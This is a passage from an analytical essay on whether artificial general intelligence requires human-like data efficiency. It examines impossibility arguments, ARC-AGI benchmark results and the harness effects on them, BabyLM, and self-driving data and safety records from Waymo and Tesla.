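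Non-ergodicity alone can't make a system impossible to model, because a line or two of arithmetic describes Peters's gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the broader claim that nobody can obtain adequate models of such systems. But natural selection produced brains without a model of a brain, and LLM developers didn't write down a model of English before training began. Landgrebe and Smith count LLMs as partial models of a complex system, so the question is how much a partial model can do. They are confident that learning systems will never acquire models that stay reliable as conditions keep changing, but this prediction about engineering doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity.

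Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against one popular argument for AGI. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so if he is right, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require knowing the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain.

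AGI doesn't require copying a brain particle by particle, just as a pocket calculator can do the same arithmetic as an abacus without simulating its wood. The difficulty of measuring 10²⁶ particles would defeat any plan to make such a copy, but it doesn't rule out AGI. The objection about a single history is weaker, because a copy that handled new situations as well as the original person would already be AGI.

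The main disagreement is whether intelligence can be separated from the rest of what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligence depends on the whole system, and cite the harm that drugs and psychiatric illness do by disturbing only part of the brain. But a fault in one chip can also crash a computer, and the same program will run on a machine with quite different chips. Fragility therefore doesn't show that every physical detail matters. Nobody has shown which details of the brain do matter, so it remains a plausible assumption that a computer could do the brain's work.

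### Whether anyone could find the right program

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They claim to prove that producing a human-like system by machine learning is nevertheless intractable, which means that the necessary time and data become astronomical as situations grow more complex. They say that this applies to future methods as well as present ones. If they are right, human-level AI is possible in principle but out of reach in practice.

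They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method. She needs to find a program *A* that fits in her computer's memory and satisfies this condition:

probability that *A* picks a human-like behaviour ≥ chance + *ε*(*n*)

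Here *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, and *ε*(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is human-like 1 per cent of the time. She has to beat that only slightly, and she doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of digits, each labeled yes or no, and promises that either a short, fast program gets every label right or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in his field.

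Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works. We could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If no program does after enough attempts, there almost certainly isn't a perfect one. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules this out, so no such method can exist.

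Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof changes the task. It starts with examples of human behaviour but ends up requiring Dr. Ingenia's method to work on any examples that a fast program could generate, including those produced by cryptographic functions, which are designed to hide patterns. Human behaviour is far more orderly. For instance, a record of people's chess moves will reflect the rules of chess.

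Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would also apply to tasks that machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The proof would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones. A class of problems can be intractable in general while many of its members are easy, so van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy says that this would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Van Rooij and colleagues would also have to rule out every built-in assumption that might make learning easier.

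Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof as it stands. It also removes the support for van Rooij and colleagues' further claim that nobody could build human-level cognition piece by piece, because they derive that claim from the theorem. He adds that he hasn't shown human behaviour to be learnable. It could still turn out to be a hard case.

Dr. Ingenia's goal also differs from that of AGI. She has to reproduce what people would do, whereas AGI only has to do the work as well as they do. An engineer can design a good bridge, for example, without matching anyone else's design. People also manage to act in the world despite similar intractability results. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* notes that choosing a rational action is intractable in some cases, and treats how people cope with a complex world as a problem for cognitive science to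 explain.

### What no learner can do

The no-free-lunch theorems also set limits on every learner, including people. No learning method is best for every possible problem, and, as Zador puts it, every learning model does badly on some distribution of data.

Three switches control a light, and they have eight possible settings. A learner has seen what the light does in six of them and must predict the other two. There are four ways to fill in the missing results. If all four are equally likely, any learner's predictions will be right half the time on average, because the six known results give no information about the other two.

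The theorems therefore rule out a learner that does well without assuming anything about the world, but not one that does well in the world people live in, where the past is a fairly good guide to the future and similar things tend to behave alike. Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function, and gives the example of convolutional networks, which learn images easily because their structure suits how natural images are organized.

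The theorems apply to people too, so the brain must have priors that suit its surroundings, and a machine would also need suitable priors. But the theorems don't limit how quickly a learner with the right priors can learn, or how many kinds of human work one set of priors can serve. They therefore give no reason to doubt that AGI is possible, though they are a reason to doubt that a "general-purpose" learning algorithm can start without priors.

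Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, shows how little data a learner could need if computation were free. It predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every possible computer program that could be producing the sequence. Before it sees any data, it gives each program a weight that depends on length:

weight = 2^(−length in bits)

A 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. As the data arrive, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match them. It predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

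Suppose that the true program is *L* bits long and produces a sequence of ones and zeros. Its output always matches the data, so the probability that the method gives to the sequence so far can't fall below 2^(−*L*). Each time the method gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves, so this can happen at most *L* times. If a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence, the method makes no more than 1,000 such mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

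No computer can run it, however. Some programs go on forever without producing any more output, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Engineers can limit the programs' length and running time, but the search is still enormous. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number. A computer that checked a billion billion programs a second would need 40,000 years to check the 100-bit ones.

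One of Knoche's readers raised Solomonoff induction as a counterexample to his statement that a learner with a flat prior needs an enormous amount of data even for simple tasks. Another pointed out that its prior isn't flat, since it strongly favours short programs. Solomonoff induction needs little data because it assumes that the world has a short description and uses unlimited computation to look for one. Practical approximations trade data for compute. Narrowing the search in advance can save computation, as when the designers of the game-playing program EMPA gave it a language suited to its games, but someone has to supply the narrower prior.

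### What the machine would cost

Great data efficiency is mathematically possible but would take an impossible amount of computation, so the argument that a practical machine could achieve it rests on the brain. A brain runs on part of a person's daily food, but that doesn't show that a computer could do the same work with so little energy. Fellous and colleagues note that digital computers use a lot of power partly because they simulate neural networks, whereas a brain's own material does the computing, down to its molecules. They think analogue chips could work in a similar way.

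Knoche argues that the brain probably doesn't use the method that trains LLMs, but that whatever learning rule it does use has to suit noisy cells with limited means of communication. Computer chips don't have those limitations, so he sees little reason to expect the brain's rule to work better on them than the LLM method does.

Estimates of the computing power needed vary. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough, which a hobbyist could afford. Knoche thinks training would take at least 1,000 times the computation such a card can provide, although the finished system might run on one. Another reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that a gaming card could need years or decades to train a system to adult level, even if it had enough memory.

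A large AI company could easily afford a thousand gaming cards, but Knoche's figure is a minimum. Showing that the machine is affordable requires a maximum, and Byrnes's guess is a weak basis for one. If computing keeps getting cheaper, though, a high cost would delay such a machine without ruling it out.

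## How far present systems are from it

Most tests of data efficiency measure how well a trained system handles an unfamiliar task after a few examples or a short time exploring. The best known are the three versions of ARC-AGI, a series Chollet began in 2019 alongside his measure of intelligence. Scores on all three have risen so fast that even accounts from early 2026 are out of date.

### Puzzles with a few worked examples

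ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles made of small coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees three to five pairs of "before" and "after" grids. An unstated rule, such as reflecting a shape across a red line, turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. The solver then has two attempts to produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every cell correct. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, chain several rules together or use symbols whose meaning depends on their surroundings. People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

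Most of the scores below come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the series. The last comes from the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 77% | 60% |
| Best open-source competition entry, 2024 | 53.5% | – |
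| Competition winner, 2025 (NVARC) | – | 24% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 93% | 68.8% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, early 2026 | over 96% | 84.6% |
| Competition winner, December 2026 (Fields Model) | – | 91.25% |

The human score of 100 per cent that writers often cite is for panels of people who between them solved every puzzle. By early 2026 the leading models had outscored the average individual on both versions. The rows are not strictly comparable, because competition entries run without internet access on limited hardware and are tested on a separate set of hidden puzzles.

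Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose once developers let systems use more computation on each puzzle, either by reasoning at length before answering or by test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters using the puzzle's own examples. Larger LLMs alone did not produce the rise, since *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that LLMs without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The extra computation was expensive at first. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle, against about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later.

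The foundation that runs the series, which Chollet co-founded, believes that training on similar puzzles also inflated the scores, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of this type, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few kinds of puzzle would still be new to it. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the series' own colour code, although the prompt did not mention it. The model's training had clearly included ARC material. But many of the puzzles have been public since 2019, so its use of the code doesn't show how much it had trained on similar puzzles or how much that training raised its score.

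According to Vahdati and colleagues, the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Human test-takers averaged 60 per cent without special training, although they had a lifetime's experience of seeing shapes. Results from CompressARC, a much smaller program, suggest that some puzzles need no such preparation. It has 76,000 parameters and trains on each puzzle separately, yet it solved between 20 and 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1.

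### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces worked examples with exploration. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a handful of keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures. They also checked that new games differed from earlier ones. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too alike.

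The score for a level compares the system's actions with a person's:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25 per cent, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 per cent. The foundation stops its own runs at five times the human count, so a system that needs more actions than that gets nothing. Using fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, but no game can contribute more than 100 per cent. Later levels carry more weight than early ones.

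To set the human count, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked the players who finished by their number of actions and used the middle player's count, or the higher of the middle two. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level, so the claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one. Because only finishers were ranked, a machine is compared with the more capable players on the hardest levels, where many others may have dropped out.

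Only moves count as actions. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how little real experience the system needs, regardless of how much it calculates. Byrnes thinks comparisons between AI and people should count imagined practice, so he would want the total to include it.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Opus 4.6, which had solved most of the puzzles in the earlier versions. (Vahdati and colleagues give 13 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2025 preview, which used different games and was won by a purpose-built search program.) One possible reason for the drop is that people see a picture while a model receives 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent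 on one public game when researchers gave it a hand-built set of tools, so it could evidently read the grid. On another public game, it scored zero with or without the tools.

By September 2026 the results were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. They differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what it retains from earlier turns. In the Standard harness, the model selects notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it grows long.

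Retaining the reasoning made a bigger difference than increasing it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

The Standard harness partly tests how well a model can write notes for its own later use. It is the fairer harness for comparing models, because they all work under the same conditions, but the adapter is probably fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for its successor, Astra. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which did not come from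 the Standard harness.

TNW's headline still overstates the harness's contribution. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving Sol the same two aids, retained reasoning and a condensed history. If Sol started from about 7.8 per cent, tripling its score would bring it to only about 23 per cent. Astra itself must account for most of the remaining gap to 99.9 per cent.

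ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This presumably describes the adapter runs, since a system that efficient would score far above 62.7 per cent. Astra also turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. The game-playing program EMPA did something similar, but in a language its designers supplied. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in a statement printed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model made a leap both in how efficiently it learns and in what it can solve. His organization made the test, but OpenAI chose the statement for a product launch.

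On this evidence, a trained system can learn a small, unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person needs, but it still costs more. The adapter run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 a game.

The scores also don't measure how much Astra had practised on similar games beforehand. The foundation keeps the test games private and made them unlike the 25 public ones, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized them. It could still have trained on invented look-alikes, which the foundation suspects happened with the earlier versions.

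Faisal (2026) says in the December news report *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter. In the separate competition, where entries run offline, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, and Fields Model finished 1.40 points behind. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built. Their scores therefore depend partly on whatever their designers knew about this type of game, and are weaker evidence of general learning than Astra's.

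### Generalizing from one number

In the number game, a player sees one to four numbers from an unstated set and says whether other numbers up to 100 belong to it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compares LLMs with existing records of human play, in which at least nine people had judged each number. Bazigaran and Sohn gave OpenAI's o1-mini the same 255 sets of examples, ten times each. They also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B.

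Given a single number such as 15, people tended to accept numbers close to it and others that fit a simple rule, such as multiples of 5. The o1-mini model mostly accepted only the given number. It did better with two or three examples, and with four it matched the researchers' statistical model of the task about as closely as people did. The other three LLMs generalized less well than o1-mini.

The statistical model suggests why. If a set has *k* members and someone draws *n* examples from it at random, the probability of those particular examples is:

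(1/*k*)ⁿ

Drawing 2 and 8 is therefore about 69 times as likely from the six powers of two between 2 and 64 as from the 50 even numbers. People's answers fit a learner that combines these probabilities with how plausible each set was beforehand, then averages over many candidate sets. The answers from o1-mini better fit a learner that picks whichever set makes the examples most probable. After one example, that is always the set containing only that number, which gives the example a probability of 1, so the learner can't generalize from it.

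However, the game has no correct answer, and the study measures only how closely a model resembles people. "Only 15" is a cautious reply to a vague question, and the prompts also asked for a plain yes or no. More importantly, all four models had successors by the time Astra was learning whole games in 2026, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer models. Although their result is good evidence about o1-mini, it is weak evidence about the limits of LLMs.

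### Training on a child's supply of words

None of these tests counts the data used to train the system beforehand. The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, limits that data by having entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child may hear by the early teens.

On the competition's combined score, which gives a lot of weight to grammar, the best entries in the first round beat a model trained on trillions of words. The winning design in the 2024 round learned both to fill in missing words and to predict the next word. It did well on grammar but only modestly better than guessing on a test of basic physical and social knowledge. No entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organizers' baseline models. Entries that used more computation generally scored higher.

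The amount of language a child encounters is therefore enough for a network to learn much of English grammar, especially if it trains on the same text many times. This is consistent with Frank's judgement that models trained on so little text could not write coherently, because choosing the more grammatical of two sentences is much easier than writing a page. The results don't help explain how children come to understand so much about the world while learning grammar.

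### What one more skill costs

People can learn the number game and the ARC games in minutes, but they need months or years to learn the skills that companies pay for. Evidence about those skills is weaker. Much of it comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where Patel writes that training a model takes hundreds of experts per skill and hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

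Developers choose the number of attempts per problem, so anyone with access to a training run could check it. The number of experts is only an estimate, and the data companies' revenues are totals across all skills. None of these figures shows how much each extra example improves performance on a new skill.

The research group Epoch found that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by only four months. Patel takes this as further, indirect evidence that progress comes mainly from data, because competitors can copy data by questioning a public model but can't copy its training methods that way. But methods also spread when researchers change employers or publish papers, which could also explain the short lag.

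The opposing claim is that a model with rich enough preparation can learn an unfamiliar notation or piece of software from one reading. Knoche has argued this for notation. Anyone who uses these systems can find examples, but they are only anecdotes unless someone also counts the failures and tests people on the same material.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments in which LLMs seemed unable to match verbs with their subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The experimenters had given instructions to people but not to the models. When Andrew Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt in 2024, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, even though the prompt contained less information than the human volunteers had received.

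That result is a measured success from two examples, and it shows that unfair tests can mislead. But the model had already learned English grammar from an enormous amount of text, so the examples probably showed it what the task was without teaching it anything about verbs.

Lappin also describes a harder test, which asks whether one sentence from a computer science paper follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Scores combine two kinds of accuracy, and the maximum is 100. The better of two LLMs, Llama-2, scored 52 with three examples in its prompt. A smaller network trained on the task scored 77, non-experts scored 80 and experts scored 89. This supports Patel, since a few examples did not work as well as training. However, this result, like much of the evidence in Lappin's review, comes from models that are several generations old.

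The two claims are compatible if examples in a prompt work well for skills close to what a model already knows, and other skills have to come from training. Astra's results are harder to reconcile with Patel's view, because each game had its own rules and Astra learned them in about as few moves as people did. But the games use simple shapes and take people about 20 minutes at most, and the player sees immediately when a level is complete, whereas a lawyer's draft comes with no such signal. Part of the demand for experts may therefore be due to the difficulty of judging the work rather than to models learning slowly.

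A direct test would be to give people and a model the manual for software released after the model was trained, then count their errors as they work through the same tasks. Repeating the test a week later would show whether any of the learning had lasted. Patel's and Knoche's claims imply different results. None of the studies described here comes close to such a test.

### Bouchard's evidence a year later

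In October 2025 Bouchard pointed out that the best AI systems scored under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while people scored about 100 per cent. The human figure was a panel's score, so it exaggerated the gap between AI and an average person. The AI figure was out of date within a few months. Bouchard also expected AI systems to fail at video games they had never seen, and not to improve rapidly at tasks requiring a series of actions. The first expectation was still right when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, but six months later both looked wrong, at least for simple turn-based games.

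Bouchard's thesis is that scaling does not provide the quick learning that general intelligence requires. This is broader than what any of these indicators measures. Still, anyone who counted low scores as evidence for the thesis has to count high scores as evidence against it, though high scores are weaker evidence if a slow learner could easily have obtained them.

Suppose a reader began with 80 per cent confidence in the thesis, and thought high scores 90 per cent likely if it was false. If practice on look-alike puzzles gave slow learners an even chance of high scores, the reader's confidence should fall to 69 per cent:

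(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69

If slow learners had only a 10 per cent chance, it should fall to 31 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show that the argument depends on whether task-specific training explains the rise.

Preparation specific to the test probably explains a good part of the high scores on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation that runs the test thinks so, the 2025 winners relied on huge numbers of artificial puzzles, and the 2026 winner built a system for the competition. The scores refute Bouchard's indicator but weaken the thesis only to a limited extent. This explanation is less clear for ARC-AGI-3, where a general-purpose model outperformed systems designed for the test within six months. If OpenAI did not train Astra on similar games, its score is strong evidence that LLM-based systems can learn some new things quickly.

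Even that would not show whether scaling was responsible. The gains on ARC-AGI-1 began when developers added reasoning to models whose scores had stopped rising with size alone, and Astra's best score depended on keeping its reasoning between turns. Bouchard could say these are the kind of new ideas that scaling lacked. A critic could answer that developers got them by extending LLMs, without the new paradigm Bouchard considers necessary.

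Practice on similar tasks matters least on the day a new kind of test appears, before developers have had time to prepare for it. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the day of its release in March 2026, although a harness that preserved the model's reasoning might have raised the score. Astra took the test six months after the public games became available, so its developers had time to prepare.

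## Whether general intelligence needs data efficiency

Bouchard's case against early AGI depends on the claim that a slow learner can't do all human work, however much data its developers give it. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* supports this claim with an argument from novelty, which has two premises:

- Nearly every occupation keeps presenting new situations, and each new situation offers only a little experience to learn from.
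- A system that learns slowly can't learn enough from so little experience to cope.

One version of the argument depends on what "skill" means. Bouchard says that when people credit someone with a skill, they assume that the person can adapt. MaNa, a professional StarCraft player, might lose five games to a bizarre new strategy, but he would then work out an answer to it. On this view, a program that can't adapt never had the skill. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't help predict what machines will do. If a firm replaces its accountants with software that learns slowly, the software is doing their work whether or not people call it skilled.

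The practical version predicts that slow learners will fail at real work. Whether they do depends on a condition:

experience the system still needs ≤ experience it can get before the situation changes

The amount of experience a system needs to learn a kind of work depends on what it already knows as well as on how fast it learns. A system that needs 100 times as much experience as a person can still learn the work wherever that much is available. AGI therefore needs enough data efficiency to learn the kinds of human work where experience is scarcest, which could be close to the human level or far below it.

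### Why slow learning may be good enough

The amortised-cost reply is that wasteful training can pay if developers spread its cost over enough uses. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who must read all the public code on the website GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could then work on only one project at a time. A model is different:

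cost per task = (cost of training / number of tasks) + cost of running the model

If training a model in a skill costs a hypothetical $100 million, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each task when the model uses the skill a billion times, but $100,000 when the model uses it only 1,000 times. So the reply works best for common tasks. Patel says AI laboratories are betting that much of what software engineers, analysts and accountants do is common enough to train for in advance.

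Being able to copy a model also helps. Knoche points out that once a model exists, another copy costs only the computation it uses, which can be much cheaper than a salary. Copies can also gather experience in parallel. Suppose a driver gets used to a new kind of scooter after meeting ten of them, while a self-driving system needs 10,000 encounters. A fleet of 4,000 cars will reach that total once each car has met two or three. Pooling experience doesn't help when a single car must immediately handle something new to the fleet, such as a flooded street.

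In-context learning might let a model that learned slowly in training cope with new situations, because the model can still adapt quickly to what is in its prompt. The premise that slow learners can't cope confuses the speed of training with the speed of this adaptation. Knoche's examples include a model that follows the local conventions of a body of code within a single session. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that this kind of adaptation can go well beyond notation, at least in small tasks with clear goals. It is less clear that such temporary learning would be enough for a job that builds on months of experience.

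### Which work stays out of reach

Knoche expects human data efficiency to protect a job only if automating the work would cost more than the wages saved and the work also changes faster than developers can retrain a model or the model can adapt in context. How many jobs meet both conditions depends on the jobs as well as on AI. Patel thinks some jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, were so predictable that older technology could automate them. He counts software engineering among the jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

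Bouchard gives examples of work for which records are scarce. Nearly all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, important negotiations happen in private, and some factory tools appear in few or no videos. Bouchard asks how a system that needs at least 1,000 times as much data as a person could ever become a competent therapist.

Recordings of therapy sessions are scarce, but the multiplier comes from comparisons with programs that started from scratch, such as AlphaStar. A model trained on millions of books about people may need far fewer sessions than a new network would. Developers can also pay for practice material, as they already do for other professions. These points don't show that a model would become a good therapist, but they do mean that the number of existing recordings doesn't settle whether it could.

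The burden of proof depends on the claim. Anyone who says that slow learners will do all human work has to account for the hardest cases, because a single kind of work they can't do would refute the claim. To establish that they can't do a particular job, a critic has to show that the necessary experience can't be supplied, and Bouchard hasn't yet shown this for therapy. The claim that slow learners will transform the economy requires much less evidence than either, because it is true if they can do a large amount of work.

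### Self-driving cars

Bouchard recommends judging AI by real applications, such as self-driving cars, instead of by benchmarks. Driving is a good test of the argument from novelty because drivers encounter odd situations every day.

Self-driving systems certainly learn slowly. Patel assumes a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. He says Tesla and Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. The table assumes an average speed of 20 miles an hour and 15 waking hours a day, which gives the teenager about 88,000 hours of life experience.

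| Driving counted | Hours | Ratio to 20 hours of practice | Ratio to 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo by its public launch in 2020 (10 to 20 million miles) | 0.5 to 1 million | 25,000 to 50,000 | 6 to 11 |
| Waymo without a driver, to June 2026 (271 million miles) | 14 million | 680,000 | 150 |
| Tesla owners supervising the software (10 billion miles) | 500 million | 25 million | 5,700 |

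The launch mileage is a rough range based on Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Before it opened to the public, Waymo seems to have needed real driving time equal to only several times a teenager's waking life. But according to Knoche, the company also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Each billion adds about 570 times a teenager's waking life. All these ratios are loose, because companies don't have to train on every mile their cars drive.

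More driving data has not by itself produced more driverless service. Tesla owners had covered about 37 times as many supervised miles as Waymo's cars had covered without a driver. Yet James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's taxis had only just passed one million unsupervised miles in September 2026.

Waymo's safety record is the best evidence that a slow learner can do skilled work in a changing world. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures for five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. Waymo calculates the human rate itself, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that it applies a 32 per cent correction for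 injury crashes that people don't report. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body for American car insurers, independently found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over 50 million earlier miles. In Austin, however, it found that the cars had slightly more crashes of all kinds than human drivers.

Only a large driverless service can produce evidence of this quality. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* warns that even 100 flawless rides reveal little, because people also drive a long way between serious crashes. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over its 271 million miles, or one every 4.7 million miles. The chance that an average driver has none in *m* million miles is roughly:

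e^(−*m*/4.7)

For one million miles this is 81 per cent, so even a perfect record over Tesla's first million unsupervised miles would have shown very little about serious crashes.

Still, a machine that never drinks or looks at a phone could crash less often than the average driver while being worse at working out what to do in a strange situation. Bouchard has pointed out that a parked car is perfectly safe. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the related criticism that comparing new cars full of sensors with ordinary traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

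Waymo also makes strange situations rarer by choosing where its cars go. They drive on roads the company has mapped in advance, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it hardly ever snows in those areas. When Waymo opened its San Diego service to passengers in September 2026, it covered about 50 square miles. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway trips in several cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If Bouchard is right, we should expect this kind of failure, whereas an experienced human driver can usually get through unfamiliar roadworks without special training.

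Remote staff handle some of the remaining surprises. Waymo (2026) says that in February it had about 70 assistance agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 staff hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, so the agents can't be doing most of the driving. Waymo says they give advice and don't control the car. But a car may be unable to continue without a few seconds of advice, and nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies it questioned refused to say. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign, after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

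These restrictions have loosened quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took about a week in October. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that the company's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, across 15 American markets. Even so, Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter are only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. Its record refutes the claim that systems that learn slowly can't work in a changing world, but it doesn't show that they can do so without people to limit the changes and help them handle the ones that remain.

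### The computer in the car

Knoche thinks the small size of the onboard network explains much of self-driving's need for data. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, but a car's network has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's widely installed Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, which is very uncertain, a teenage driver's network is more than 4,000 times as large as the car's.

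A company can't easily avoid the limit by running a larger network in a data centre. Signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and the company's American staff, so a round trip takes about 300 milliseconds. A car moving at 30 miles an hour covers 13 feet in that time, and it would have no driver if the connection dropped.

Byrnes anticipated this explanation when he proposed his thought experiment of 18 years of varied experience followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that if a known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive that way, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He rejects the suggestion that such a system exists but is too big for a car or too expensive to run. Knoche replies that even the right algorithm might not be much easier to use, because of the onboard computer and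 the extra computation he expects human-like learning to need.

The car's memory explains why a company might not sell such a system, but not why nobody has demonstrated one running in a data centre and driving a simulated car. Cost or lack of interest could be the reason, but Byrnes's conclusion that no known general learner can do this is the simpler explanation. That conclusion is about data efficiency and leaves open whether driving requires it. Waymo has built a useful driver without the algorithm Byrnes describes.

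### Forecasting two arrivals

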